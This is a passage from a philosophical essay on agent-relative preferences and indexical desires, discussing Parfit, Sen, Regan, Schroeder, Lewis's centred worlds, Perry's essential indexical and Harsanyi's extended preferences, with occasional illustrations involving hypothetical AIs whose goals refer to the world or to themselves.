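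Semrau and Forcehimes, in *Non-Compliance Shouldn't Be Better*, defend a requirement close to Parfit's: a moral theory must never give each person more reason to prefer a world where everyone violates it to one where everyone complies. They use it against theories on which each agent should bring about the outcome that is best relative to that agent. Hammerton (2020), in *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat*, replies that such theories can include a version of Parfit's solution. If he is right, they can handle these cases without ranking outcomes the same way for everyone.

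The objection that self-defeat doesn't refute a theory is a serious problem for Fallenstein. *Why you must maximize expected utility*, Fallenstein's post about the two AIs, describes instrumental rationality as steering the future where you want it to go. This is a theory of individual rationality, and Parfit thinks such theories need not succeed collectively. By his standard, the fact that a second AI with the same formula would want something else is no objection to Carol's AI. Fallenstein would need another reason to treat a preference as a code for everyone. A designer who gives several machines the same formula has such a reason, but someone writing a formula for a single machine may not.

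### Love for a particular child

A parent might accept Parfit's reasoning and still be unable to act on it. Parfit describes two strangers, each with four children in mortal danger. Each can save one of their own children or three of the other's. If both save their own, two children live, and if both save the other's, six do. He thinks parents who love their children may find it impossible to let one of them die, even to save three others, and that it is better on the whole for parents to love their children in this way. He therefore accepts that parents should sometimes be disposed to act against his revised morality.

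Equal concern for all children would save the six, but it isn't what Ruth feels for Tom. She also can't express that feeling as the wish that every child be cared for by his own parents, one of Parfit's examples of an agent-neutral aim. If that were all she wanted, she would leave Tom with a stranger whenever doing so let two other parents look after their children.

Ruth doesn't have to make either change to state her wish as a property of the world, as Fallenstein demands. She can write "Tom is safe". Omar won't want Tom's safety as much as she does, but Fallenstein doesn't require people to have the same preferences, only to state them without "I" or "my". The difficulty of loving all children equally is therefore a problem for a morality that gives everyone common aims, not for Fallenstein.

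Choosing the name may help Ruth find out what she wants. Suppose she learns that the hospital swapped two babies and that Tom is another couple's son. If she would still put Tom first, "Tom is safe" was the right translation. If she would now put her biological son first, she should have written "Ruth's biological son is safe".

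## Killing one person to prevent five killings

Ruth could leave "my" out of her wish by naming Tom, because nobody else had to share it. A moral rule for everyone is harder to restate without "my". Suppose five gunmen are each about to kill an innocent person, and Jones can stop them only by killing a sixth innocent person himself. Many people think he must not do it, even though five people will then die instead of one. Hammerton (2020), in *Relativized Rankings*, uses the term "deontic constraint" for a rule that forbids a kind of act even when doing it once is the only way to stop other people from doing it more times.

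If Jones aims to minimize killings, he should kill the one person. He can't avoid this conclusion by deciding that killings are worse than other deaths. Schroeder (2007) points out in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and ‘Good’* that this would explain why nobody may murder one person to prevent two ordinary deaths, but that here both options involve killing.

If the aim names Jones, as in "Jones does not kill", Jones will refuse to kill, as he should. But the same aim gives Smith no reason to refuse when he faces the gunmen. And if Smith can stop Jones from killing somebody only by killing somebody else, the aim requires Smith to kill. Schroeder gives the example of Franz, Hans and Jens. If Franz's murders were worse than those of Hans and Jens put together, Hans and Jens should both commit murder to stop Franz from murdering. But Franz is not special, and all three men are under the same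 constraint.

If outcomes record only who kills, no single world-based preference can match the constraint against killing. When Jones can stop Smith from killing only by killing, the constraint requires ranking "Smith kills" above "Jones kills". If their positions are reversed, it requires the opposite ranking. The constraint therefore seems to have to refer to the agent, as in "that I not kill".

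One reply is to count the reason for a killing as part of the outcome. Killing to prevent other killings is arguably a different act from killing for revenge, and Hammerton reports a proposal by Tom Dougherty and Kieran Setiya that everyone could share the aim of avoiding the first kind above all. Jones would then spare the sixth person, and Smith would not kill to stop Jones. Hammerton answers with a case where both killings would be acts of revenge. Suppose Jones and Smith are both about to lose their tempers, and Jones has one padlock, which fits either man's gun cabinet. Under the constraint, Jones should lock up his own gun, but the shared aim gives him no reason to choose his cabinet over Smith's, since neither man would be killing to prevent a killing.

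A preference that "every agent ensures that he himself does not kill" gives the right verdict in the padlock case. It fails when Jones must choose between locking up his own gun and persuading Smith to lock up Smith's, because one man ensures his own restraint either way, so the preference doesn't favor either option. Adding more details to the outcomes could eventually produce a single ranking that matches every verdict. But Fallenstein's test was whether the agent really cares about those details, and Jones cares that *he* would be the killer.

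### A ranking for each person

In "Rights and Agency" (1982), Amartya Sen suggested a way to keep both the constraint and consequentialism, the idea that people should bring about the best outcome. Consequentialists had nearly always assumed that one ranking of outcomes was correct for everybody, but Sen let the ranking depend on who is evaluating. In "Evaluator Relativity and Consequential Evaluation" (1983), he asked why Desdemona's death should have the same moral value from the position of Othello, her husband and killer, as from an outsider's.

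Such a ranking has the form V(w, a). For example, each person might count his own killings ten times as heavily as other people's:

$$V(w,a) = -10 \times (\text{killings by } a) - (\text{killings by others})$$

| World | "As few killings as possible" | "Jones does not kill" | V(w, Jones) | V(w, Smith) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones kills one person | −1 | 0 | −10 | −1 |
| Smith kills one person | −1 | 1 | −1 | −10 |
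| Five gunmen kill one person each | −5 | 1 | −5 | −5 |

Jones prefers the third row to the first, so he refuses. Smith prefers the third row to the second, so he would refuse too. Neither would kill to stop the other from killing one person.

The number 10 sets a threshold for the constraint, so Jones must not kill to prevent nine killings but should kill to prevent eleven. Someone stricter can choose a larger number. The formula can't represent a ban on even the smallest risk of killing, whatever the stakes. Under such a ban, Jones ranks "nobody kills" first, "five others kill" second and "I kill" last, but he ranks any gamble with any chance of "I kill" below "five others kill". No mixture of "nobody kills" and "I kill" is then as good as "five others kill", so his preferences violate continuity.

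Hammerton describes a further complication. A man called Raskolnikov knows that he will murder several people in the next few days unless he kills one person now. Under the formula, he should kill, since that reduces his own total. Some philosophers think he still must not. Representing their view requires adding a time variable to the ranking, V(w, a, t), with extra weight only on what the agent does at t. The rule is then "I must not kill now". Raskolnikov today and Raskolnikov next week have the same formula but rank his killings differently, as two separate agents would.

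V(w, a) gives Jones and Smith different rankings, so it is the kind of function Fallenstein declined to call a direction. When Jones faces the gunmen, Smith prefers the first row to the third, so he hopes Jones will do what the theory forbids Jones to do.

One objection in Donald Regan's reply to Sen, *Against Evaluator Relativity* (1983), is that under evaluator relativity, if Jones asks for advice, Smith ought to tell him to kill, because that advice has the best consequences by Smith's ranking. Regan admits that neutral theories can also require insincere advice, for instance to someone who always does the opposite of what he is told. But in that case the adviser is still trying to get the person to do the right thing, whereas Smith is trying to get Jones to do the wrong thing.

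Defenders of the theory can add that it is very bad, relative to Smith, for Smith to talk somebody into killing. Hammerton notes that Sen seems to have answered Regan in roughly this way. Smith will then not try to persuade anyone to kill, but he will still prefer the first row if it comes about without his help. He and Jones therefore still have a conflict of interest, even though they no longer act on it.

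### What "good relative to Jones" could mean

Sen defended relative evaluations by comparing them to judgments of beauty. Mount Everest may be beautiful from five miles to the south and not from five miles to the east, and both judgments can be objective. Regan accepts this about Everest but thinks the comparison fails. The two viewers judge differently because different light reaches them. When Jones's son breaks his leg, Jones and Smith are judging the same broken leg. Jones probably ought to care more about it, but Regan doesn't think this makes the injury worse from Jones's position.

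He then asks what the word "good" can explain. Suppose Smith may simply call good whatever is good from his position. Smith must then say that Jones was right to refuse, although the result was worse. To explain why the refusal was right, Smith would have to rely on Jones's evaluation, which Smith rejects. If "good from Jones's position" means only "what Jones should bring about", it can't explain why Jones should bring it about.

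Regan thinks Sen instead meant that every such judgment refers to a position as part of its meaning, as "beautiful from the south" does. But then Jones can truly say how things rank both from his own position and from Smith's. If someone asks why he acts on the first ranking, he can answer only that it is his, or that the theory tells him to. The question doesn't arise for a theory with a single ranking. Regan concedes that this is his weakest argument and may seem to assume what it should prove. Someone who thinks "I would be the killer" is a basic reason will be satisfied with the answer that the ranking is Jones's own.

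Schroeder doubts that people understand "good relative to Jones". It can't mean "good *for* Jones", which is about his welfare. Hammerton imagines a murderer who will kill Azra and another person unless Azra kills somebody innocent. Killing would be better for Azra, since she would live, but the constraint against killing requires it to be worse relative to her. It also doesn't help to say that Franz's murders are worse "from Franz's point of view", if this means that they seem worse to him. The three men are in the same position, so Franz's murders aren't in fact worse than the others', and the theory would be using a mistake to explain the constraint.

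A theory may introduce a new term, as physics introduced "electron", if the term helps explain things. Schroeder replies that the choice of word then shouldn't matter, and we could just as well say that everyone should bring about what is most "orange relative to" them. That sounds much less attractive, so he suspects that the appeal came from the ordinary word "good".

Much of the appeal comes from the idea that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome. If "best" means "best relative to the speaker", then when Smith says this, he means that everybody, including Jones, may do what is best relative to Smith. But that would allow Jones to kill the sixth person, which Sen's kind of theory was supposed to forbid. In *Not So Promising After All* (2006), Schroeder had already used a similar argument against the philosopher Douglas Portmore.

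Hammerton thinks these doubts are not decisive. Suppose a parent saves two strangers from a flood and leaves her own child to drown. A critic might well say that her child's drowning was worse from her position as a parent. The critic would be blaming her, not commenting on her welfare. Some philosophers also define a good state of affairs as one it is fitting to desire. If it is fitting for a mother to want her own child's rescue most, how good a state of affairs is will vary between people.

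Schroeder objects that on this definition "simply good" would have to mean "good relative to everyone". It would then be a contradiction to say that it is simply better for Jones to kill but worse relative to him, because "everyone" includes Jones. Hammerton reports that Jussi Suikkanen answers by defining "simply good" as good relative to an impartial spectator, who can prefer one killing to five while Jones prefers not to kill. This gives the phrase a meaning, but the constraint then rests on a claim about what it is fitting for Jones to want, which a critic of the constraint will dispute.

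### Moore, Broad and the egoist

Philosophers had argued about a simpler V(w, a) long before Sen. Ethical egoism holds that each person should pursue his own good. G. E. Moore claimed in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that this view contradicts itself. When a man speaks of "my own good", Moore argued, he can only mean that something he gets is good, or that his getting it is good. In both cases, what he calls good is good absolutely, and everyone has reason to promote it. An egoist who says that each person's own happiness is the sole good is therefore saying that many different things are each the only good thing.

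C. D. Broad replied in a 1942 essay on Moore's ethics that an egoist can admit that his neighbour's happiness is exactly as good as his own. The egoist claims only that his duty is to produce good experiences in himself, and that his neighbour's duty is to produce them in the neighbour. This position is consistent, although it conflicts with the view that people have a duty to produce good experiences whoever has them. Moore had assumed that view without proving it.

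Regan agrees that egoism isn't contradictory, but thinks Moore was close to the truth that the egoist can't derive each person's duties from how good the results are. Broad's egoist avoids Moore's objection by giving up that derivation. He accepts that two experiences can be equally good, but has a duty to produce only one of them. The idea of absolute goodness still has defenders. Hurka (2021), in *Against 'Good For'/'Well-Being', for 'Simply Good'*, argues that "good for" gives ethics no useful evaluative concept separate from Moore's.

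Fallenstein's objection to "I" is milder than Moore's, since it leaves an egoist called Jones free to want Jones to be happy.

Jones can also give Broad's answer when he faces the gunmen. He can agree with Smith that five killings are worse than one and still say that he must not kill.

### What a ranking can represent

Some philosophers have tried to fit the constraint, and much else, into consequentialism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to "consequentialize" a moral theory is to rank outcomes so that always choosing the best one gives the same verdicts as the theory, or nearly the same. James Dreier's method is to count whatever the theory treats as morally relevant among the consequences. For example, if a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence.

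Brown's *Consequentialize This* (2011) describes how frustrating this is for an opponent, who offers a counterexample and is then told that he was a consequentialist all along. If the method worked for every theory, consequentialism would be empty, because "an act is right if and only if it maximises the good" would be no more informative than "an act is right if and only if it is right".

Brown makes the task as easy as he can. He lets an outcome be an entire possible world, and asks only that the two theories agree about which acts are right, whatever their reasons. Someone might object that a new theory with the same verdicts still isn't the old theory. In reply, Brown allows "the good" to be a theoretical term for whatever people ought to maximise. But he still finds that a theory must meet three conditions, which he calls agent neutrality, no moral dilemmas and dominance.

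Agent neutrality excludes the constraint on killing. "The good" is supposed to be one thing that everyone ought to maximise, but under that constraint Jones and Smith have different things to maximise. An early draft of Brown's paper, which Schroeder quotes, was more permissive and let goodness depend on the agent, the available alternatives and the world from which he evaluates them. With so many variables, a ranking can match almost anything, but it is far from the original idea of a single good that everyone ought to maximise.

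The condition about dilemmas affects people who think that Jones does wrong whatever he does, because he must not kill the one and must not let the five die. At least one of his two options is as good as the other, so a theory that always permits the best option cannot say that both are wrong. *Consequentializing moral dilemmas* (2020) examines several ways around this and concludes that they either create dilemmas where there intuitively are none or rely on unsupported assumptions.

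A single ranking also can't match verdicts that reverse when another option appears, unless the outcomes are described more fully. Alice's choice of bonus reversed in this way when the email arrived.

Even when V gives the right verdicts, it can be a clumsy way to reach them. Schroeder points out that an ordinary moral theory only has to list murder as wrong. The relative theory needs separate facts about what is worse relative to Franz, to Hans and to Jens, and its defenders then have to explain why these facts are so alike. They can answer that one formula with a variable generates them all, as V does in the table. But that formula seems to be just the ordinary rule, "no one may murder", written as a ranking.

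### Nagel's change of mind

Thomas Nagel once held a view stronger than Fallenstein's. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), he argued that a person must be able to see his own reasons impersonally, as the reasons of one person among others. Suppose Jones is in the path of a truck. If his only principle is that each person has reason to protect himself, he can conclude impersonally that the man in the road has a reason to jump. But the principle gives him no reason to want the man to jump unless he adds "and that man is me". Nagel thought this left Jones divided between two views of the same event, and he called that division a kind of solipsism. He concluded that a genuine reason for one person to promote something must be a reason for anyone to promote it.

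Even when Jones's wish is reworded without "I", as "Jones is safe", it satisfies this demand only if other people also have reason to promote Jones's safety.

Nagel later abandoned the conclusion, accepting in *The Limits of Objectivity* (1980) and *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that some reasons are agent-relative, including reasons not to harm people. In his example, a driver whose friends are badly hurt in a crash on a lonely road could twist a child's arm until the child's grandmother lets him use a car. Nagel thinks the driver has a reason not to do it, even though the child's pain would be a smaller evil than his friends' injuries. He would have to aim at the child's pain and adjust his actions to make sure it hurts. An outsider can recognise this reason without having an equal reason to prevent arm-twisting everywhere.

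Schroeder traces part of Nagel's early view to an assumption that every reason is a reason to promote some state of affairs. Without that assumption, everyone, including Franz, Hans and Jens, could have the same reason not to murder. Their reasons differ only when we restate this as a reason for Franz to promote "Franz does not murder", a reason for Hans to promote "Hans does not murder", and so on.

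### An aim or a limit

The constraint may therefore be a limit on what Jones does to achieve his aims, and not one of the aims. Robert Nozick called such limits side constraints. Let U(w) be minus the number of killings in w, and let P(a) be the set of things that agent a can do without killing anyone. Jones then chooses

$$\text{the act in } P(\text{Jones}) \text{ that leads to the highest } U(w)$$

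and Smith does the same with P(Smith). The two sets differ, as they did for the two AIs, but U is the same for both men. If they share their beliefs, they rank all the joint policies in which neither of them kills in the same order. Either of them would gladly jam the gunmen's rifles or call the police.

This is also closer to how people explain themselves. Regan, who credits the point to Parfit, observes that parents who favour their own child would readily admit that a benefit to the neighbour's child is just as good. Similarly, Jones needn't think that his one killing would be a worse event than the gunmen's five. He thinks he isn't permitted to do it.

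Not everybody accepts this division. *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value* agrees that such restrictions don't fit a theory that grounds all reasons in value, and concludes that we have to give up either the restrictions or the theory. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, defends "de se consequentialism" (from the Latin for "about oneself") and claims that it makes the constraint consistent with a neutral account of value.

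If the constraint is a limit, the gunmen case doesn't refute the view that final aims should be about the world. But if Jones should refuse, a single ranking of worlds shared by everybody can't guide every choice. Fallenstein doesn't need a shared ranking, and Jones could simply follow V(w, Jones). If Jones instead keeps the neutral U and adds a limit, his direction no longer settles what he will do, and anyone who writes down his wishes for somebody else to carry out must include the limit.

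The limit is hard to word. "Whoever executes this must not kill" allows the executor to hire a killer, much as Alice's AI could have asked another AI to plan her life. Treating "Nobody kills" as an aim brings back the original problem, because that aim may call for one killing to prevent five.

The limit is also somewhat in tension with the aim. Suppose Jones could take a pill that would remove his scruples about killing, just before he meets the gunmen. Under U he should take it, because there would then be one killing instead of five, and swallowing a pill kills nobody. If he refuses, he must care about something besides the number of killings, perhaps that Jones not become a killer, which is an aim he can state using his own name.

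## Two gods who do not know which one they are

Jones can use his own name to state his aim because he knows that he is Jones. In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) imagined two gods who could not do this. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each knows exactly which possible world they live in, so he knows every fact about it, including what each god throws. But neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis suggests that they may see every part of their world equally well, so that neither can tell where he is looking from.

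If one god found out that he was the one throwing manna, he would know more than before. But he wouldn't have learned a new fact about the world, because he already knew every fact about it. Lewis concludes that some knowledge isn't knowledge of which world is actual.

Some philosophers would reply that the gods don't know every fact. They think there could be a second world, exactly like the first except that the gods have changed places, and that a god who can't tell which mountain is his can't tell which of these worlds he lives in. Lewis answers that we can suppose the god knows which world he lives in too. His world still has two mountains, and for all he knows he could be on either. He even knows whichever fact he would express by saying "I am on the tallest mountain", but he doesn't know which fact that is.

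### The shopper with the torn sack

John Perry (1979) gives an everyday example of the same ignorance in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*. He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket counter, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each lap, but Perry never caught up with anyone. Then he realised that he was the shopper, and he stopped and straightened the sack in his cart.

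Perry had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. His new belief was "I am making a mess". He calls "I" an essential indexical because, he argues, no name or description can replace it in explaining why he stopped. The belief that John Perry was making a mess explains why he stopped only if we assume he also believed that he was John Perry. If he had thought he was Charles de Gaulle, the belief that de Gaulle was making a mess would have explained his stopping just as well.

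In another of his examples, a professor wants to be on time for a department meeting and knows that it starts at noon. At noon he sits motionless in his office, and he sets off only when he comes to believe that the meeting starts *now*. He had wanted to be on time all along, so a new belief, not a new aim, must explain his action.

### Worlds with a marked inhabitant

Lewis discusses a way of representing such thoughts that W. V. Quine had considered earlier. In Quine's example, a cat with a dog behind it wants to be on the roof and fears being in the dog's jaws. Some worlds contain two cats just like it, one on a roof and one in a dog's jaws. If we describe the cat's desire and fear as being only about which world is actual, such a world seems to be both what it wants and what it fears. Quine's solution was to mark a point in the world, inside one of the cats. The cat wants the world with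 the mark in the cat on the roof, and fears the same world with the mark in the other cat.

A centred world can also mark an individual instead of a point. It is then a pair (w, i), where w is a world and i, the centre, is one of its inhabitants. "There are two gods" is true whichever god is the centre, but "I throw manna" is true only if the centre is the god who throws manna. So V(w, a) is a utility function over centred worlds, and a preference is world-based if V stays the same whichever inhabitant of a world is the centre.

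Lewis thinks decision theory can adopt centred worlds with very little change. The agent spreads her probabilities over pairs instead of worlds, and the expected utility of an act A becomes

$$EU(A) = \sum_{(w,i)} P_A(w,i)\,V(w,i)$$

If an agent is certain who she is, she gives all her probability to pairs with herself as the centre, and the formula reduces to the ordinary one.

Centred worlds also help to explain how two people can share a belief that is true of only one of them. Perry described a madman, Heimson, who believes that he is David Hume. Hume correctly believed the same of himself. On Lewis's view, both men attribute to themselves the property of being Hume, and only Hume has it. Perry preferred to give each belief two objects. One is a pair made up of a person and a property, such as Heimson and being Hume. The other is a function that takes any believer and returns the corresponding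 pair. Hume and Heimson share the function, whereas Heimson and a psychiatrist he has convinced share the pair.

Perry's function corresponds to the rule that Francis and Charles shared, and Perry's pair corresponds to the ranking that Charles shared with his general. Lewis thinks Perry's scheme works but that his own is simpler. For preferences, though, Perry's distinction is worth keeping.

### Wanting to be the other god

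Lewis's gods like their world so much that they want every fact about it to hold. Neither cares much which of the two gods he is. Lewis then supposes that one of them did want to be the god on the tallest mountain. This god would want something more, but there is no further fact about the world for him to want.

That makes his wish hard to restate in the way Fallenstein asks. Jones could replace "I" with "Jones", but if the god writes "the manna god lives on the tallest mountain", he already knows that this is true and still doesn't know whether he has what he wants. "The thunder god lives on the tallest mountain" doesn't help either, because he knows that it is false.

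*Selfless Desires* (Nolan 2005) gives an example with humans. Two amnesiacs, D and E, wake up in identical hospital wards, and each hears that D has hours of painful surgery ahead while E will recover smoothly. Each knows what will happen to both patients but still hopes not to be D. D's hope can't be that D is not D, which is impossible, and E's can't be that E is not D, which is trivially true.

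Such a wish doesn't seem to be about which world is actual, so it is the best evidence so far that U(w) can't express everything people want. But the gods can't act on it, because they can't change anything. Suppose now that there is a lever that makes them trade mountains. (They can no longer know every fact, because a world includes their own future acts, so suppose they know everything except whether anyone will pull the lever.) If a god thinks he is on the tallest mountain with probability p, he expects to end up there with probability p if nobody pulls the lever and 1 − p if he pulls it. At p = 1/2 he has no reason to prefer either. Once both gods learn where they are, the thunder god wants to pull the lever and the manna god wants to stop him.

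Each god can now write his wish using a description of himself, as Jones did. The two descriptions give opposite rankings of the worlds with and without a trade, so the gods have a conflict of interest even though they know the same facts and share the wish "I live on the tallest mountain". The case therefore limits Fallenstein's method of rewriting preferences, but it also supports the claim that agents can share an indexical wish without ranking the worlds the same way.

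### Knowing where one is

An example from Lewis shows that preferences don't have to mention "I", even if beliefs sometimes must, as with Perry's shopper. Even if Carol's AI can't act without knowing that it is Carol's AI, what it wants doesn't have to refer to the AI.

Perry's character Rudolf Lingens is an amnesiac lost in a library. He has read that one amnesiac is lost in Stanford's library, where the way out is down, and another in the Widener Library at Harvard, where the way out is up. He knows that he is one of the two. There are four kinds of world, depending on which way each man goes. Lewis's Lingens wants to get out himself. The two middle columns below show his preferences, with an escape scored as 1. The last column is for a more generous Lingens, who wants as many of the two men as possible to get out.

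| World | V, if he is at Stanford | V, if he is at Widener | U: number who get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go down | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stanford man down, Widener man up | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Stanford man up, Widener man down | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both go up | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Let p be Lingens's probability that he is at Stanford. Lewis's Lingens gets out with probability p if he goes down and 1 − p if he goes up. The generous Lingens also counts the other man, whose chance of escape, k, doesn't depend on what Lingens does. Going down is worth p + k to him, and going up is worth 1 − p + k. Both versions of Lingens should go down if p is more than 1/2 and up if it is less.

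So the generous Lingens needs the belief "I am at Stanford" just as much as the selfish one does, because without it he can't tell which way to go on the stairs. But his preference ranks worlds the same way wherever he is, and the other amnesiac could adopt it word for word and want the same thing.

Carol's AI and Alice's AI can be in the same position as the two gods. Suppose both want no missile to be fired. Carol's AI has to know that it controls the silos before it can know what it can do and that guarding them is its job. Its preference is still the same as that of Alice's AI, so a ban on indexical preferences still allows an agent to have indexical beliefs.

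### Whether "I" is special

Some philosophers doubt that even the beliefs need special treatment. Stokke distinguishes two claims that examples like Perry's have inspired, both of which have critics. Essentialism is the claim that *de se* thoughts, in which someone thinks of herself as herself, are necessary for intentional action. Exceptionalism is the claim that these thoughts require us to give up the usual accounts of belief and desire.

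Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013) that the whole topic rests on an illusion. As Morgan (2023) explains, they and Ofra Magidor suggest that the examples illustrate something true of all thoughts. If we explain an action by citing a belief, we can't always replace one name in the belief with another name for the same thing and still explain the action.

Perry's own paper contains material for an example without "I". Patrick thinks the dean is wise and wants his advice. The dean is Frank's neighbour, but Patrick has never heard of Frank. Patrick will go into the garden if we tell him that the dean is there, but not if we tell him that Frank's neighbour is there. Nobody concludes that "the dean" is an essential expression that requires a new theory of belief. On this view, Perry's failure to stop when he believed that the shopper with the torn sack was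 making a mess is no more mysterious than Patrick's failure to go into the garden. Magidor speaks of "the myth of the de se", and her main target is Lewis's claim that we need centred worlds.

The comparison works well for the shopper but less well for the gods. Patrick lacks a fact that we can tell him without using "I", namely that the dean is Frank's neighbour, whereas the gods lack no such fact. Perry makes a similar point about two lost campers who trust the same guidebook. They could agree on which of its sentences are true and still disagree about where they are. Perry (2022) maintains in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* that there are, in the sense he intended. A doubter could still answer that the gods know the facts under some names and not under others.

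If the doubters are right, we lose an argument for indexical preferences, because the example of the two gods no longer shows that someone can wish for something that no description of the world captures. But Francis and Charles would still fight over Milan, whichever theory of the thought "I should rule Milan" is best.

### Worlds in which the agent does not exist

Lewis thought we could treat all desires, not just some, as desires about oneself. On his account, someone who wants there to be no avoidable misery wants to have the property of living in a world without it. He compares this "saintly crusader" to a snob who wants to live in a better part of town, since each wants to be in a nice place.

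Nolan objects that many ordinary desires rank worlds in which the person who has them doesn't exist. Many people would prefer the Axis powers to have lost the Second World War even if they would then never have been born. Nolan would much rather his parents had lived happily without children than been tortured to death before conceiving him. In Lewis's terms, a preference about the war becomes the wish to live in a world where the Axis lost, which can't rank two worlds if the person lives in neither. Nolan thinks a crusader with only that kind of wish would suffer from "cosmic squeamishness", because he would want not to be around when terrible things happen, unlike a humanitarian, who wants them not to happen.

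If the centre of a world must be one of its inhabitants, V(w, Alice) is undefined for any world without Alice. U(w) is defined for every world, so an AI that wants paperclips can rank a world in which nobody ever built it. We could also define V for worlds that lack the agent. Nolan thinks wishes about oneself need something like this too, because people sometimes wish they had never been born.

A follower of Lewis might reply that such worlds make no difference to what anyone does, because someone who is choosing already knows that she exists. Nolan grants that Lewis's account is adequate for some purposes, but he thinks the difference can still help predict choices. Suppose two people are each offered a life in which they never meet anyone poor. Nolan guesses that someone who wants only to live in a world without poverty is more likely to accept than someone who wants there to be no poverty.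 The difference can also affect choices when people have strange beliefs. If a charlatan claims to have a time machine and offers to erase people from history, Nolan's character Sadsack, who wants most of all never to have existed, is more likely than most people to pay him.

Nolan's examples therefore favour Fallenstein's way of writing preferences, at least for the humanitarian. Giving every wish a hidden "I" would misdescribe some people's concern for others.

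### One ranking of lives for everybody

Welfare economists have also used preferences over pairs of worlds and people, to compare how well off different people are. Suppose a person's life goes better the more it satisfies her preferences. Makena's preferences then determine which lives are better for her, and Laurence's determine which are better for him, but we can't tell from either ranking whether Makena is better off than Laurence. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, examine a solution that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi and uses people's *extended preferences*, such as a preference for being Makena and eating meat over being Laurence and eating fish. If everyone ranked all such pairs the same way, we could use that ranking to judge who is better off.

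Makena's preference can't be that Makena should be Laurence, because nothing could make that true. One proposal is to ask what she would rather learn if she had forgotten who she was. Greaves and Lederman think she needn't forget anything. Her preference ranks centred worlds, as the god's wish to be on the tallest mountain does. People can also prefer things they know to be false, as when a sick woman who knows she won't recover still prefers to be well.

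Harsanyi believed that everybody's extended preferences must ultimately be the same. *A cause of preference is not an object of preference* (Broome 1993) reconstructs his argument. People's preferences differ because of their upbringing, biology and circumstances, so we should include these causes in the descriptions of the lives they are comparing. People would then compare a life of adventure, together with everything that makes someone love adventure, with a quiet life and everything that makes someone love quiet. No cause then seems to be left that could make two people rank these lives differently.

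Broome answers that something can cause a preference without being what the preference is about. In his example, a person's age determines how much she cares about comfort c and excitement e. If t is her age, we can represent her preferences by

$$f(c,e;\,t) = \frac{t}{100}\log c + \Bigl(1-\frac{t}{100}\Bigr)\log e$$

or, multiplying by 100/t, by

$$g(c,e;\,t) = \log c + \Bigl(\frac{100}{t}-1\Bigr)\log e$$

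At any one age, f and g rank all combinations of comfort and excitement in the same order. If she has 100 units of comfort and 10 of excitement, and the logarithms are to base 10, then f rises from 1.25 to 1.5 as she goes from 25 to 50, while g falls from 5 to 3. These numbers don't measure how she feels about her age, because t only determines her preferences about comfort and excitement. If they did, she would both like and dislike growing older.

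Harsanyi's universal function has the same structure. It takes the causes that have acted on someone and returns her ranking of lives. Everyone can share this function, but it contains many rankings and doesn't combine them into one.

Broome prefers the life of an academic with an academic's values to the life of a financial adviser with an adviser's values. He knows that he wouldn't care much about knowledge if he were the adviser, but he cares about it now, and he ranks the two lives by his present values. The adviser would probably rank them the other way. Even if the description of each life includes the causes of that person's values, those causes still influence how each of them ranks the lives. Broome also doubts that the disagreement must come from ignorance or irrationality, since there may be no fact about which life is better.

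Greaves and Lederman agree that people's extended preferences differ, and they show that the differences can make trouble even where people agree. Suppose Olga values learning and Neil values money, and they rank four lives like this, from best to worst:

| Olga's ranking | Neil's ranking |
|---|---|
| Being Neil, an academic | Being Olga, a banker |
| Being Olga, an academic | Being Neil, a banker |
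| Being Olga, a banker | Being Neil, an academic |
| Being Neil, a banker | Being Olga, an academic |

If each person's own preferences determine which life is better for that person, Olga is better off as an academic than as a banker, and Neil is better off as a banker than as an academic. Olga and Neil also agree on two comparisons. Both would rather be Olga the banker than Neil the banker, and Neil the academic than Olga the academic. If we respect their agreement as well, we get a circle:

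$$\text{Olga academic} \succ \text{Olga banker} \succ \text{Neil banker} \succ \text{Neil academic} \succ \text{Olga academic}$$

We could prevent this by requiring everyone to accept each person's preferences about that person's own life, so that Olga would have to rank Neil the banker above Neil the academic. Greaves and Lederman think any theory of this kind will contradict people's preferences about their own lives, leave too many lives impossible to compare, or take on other commitments that are hard to accept. In *Extended preferences* (1998), Broome concludes that comparisons of well-being need some other basis.

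### Agreeing about every life and still disagreeing

Even if Harsanyi were right, a shared ranking of lives wouldn't make people allies. Suppose Makena and Laurence must share one dish, and both accept these values for the four possible lives:

| | Being Makena | Being Laurence |
|---|---|---|
| They share meat | 10 | 2 |
| They share fish | 3 | 8 |

They agree that being Makena with meat is best and being Laurence with meat is worst, and they agree about how far apart the four lives are. But Makena knows she is Makena, so when she chooses a dish she compares 10 with 3 and wants meat. Laurence compares 2 with 8 and wants fish. As Greaves and Lederman point out, an ordinary preference normally keeps the centre fixed.

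Makena and Laurence agree about more than people with identical tastes do, since they also agree on how her life compares with his. Yet they rank the two available worlds in opposite orders, so they have a conflict of interest in Fallenstein's sense. This shows that people can share a ranking of centred worlds without sharing the ranking of worlds that Fallenstein's argument requires. It is no objection to Harsanyi's project, which was meant to compare well-being, not to prevent such conflicts.

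They could turn one into the other by giving each world the average of its two values:

$$U(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[V(w,\text{Makena}) + V(w,\text{Laurence})\bigr]$$

Sharing meat is then worth 6 and sharing fish 5.5, so if both adopted U they would order the meat. But their agreement about the four lives doesn't commit them to adopting U. Laurence can accept every number in the table and still prefer the fish, because he is the one who would have to eat the meat.

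## A selfish person about to be copied

Makena and Laurence could agree about every life and still want different dishes, because each knew which of the two to be selfish about. The same conflict can arise for one person who is about to be copied. Wei Dai describes such a case in the discussion of his LessWrong post *Where do selfish values come from?* An egoist knows that a machine will copy her, and that one of the copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for herself and two units for the other copy.

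Call the egoist Nora, and suppose she thinks she is equally likely to wake up as either copy.

| The chooser's option | Pleasure for the chooser | Pleasure for the other copy | Value to Nora before the copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Give | 0 | 2 | 1 |

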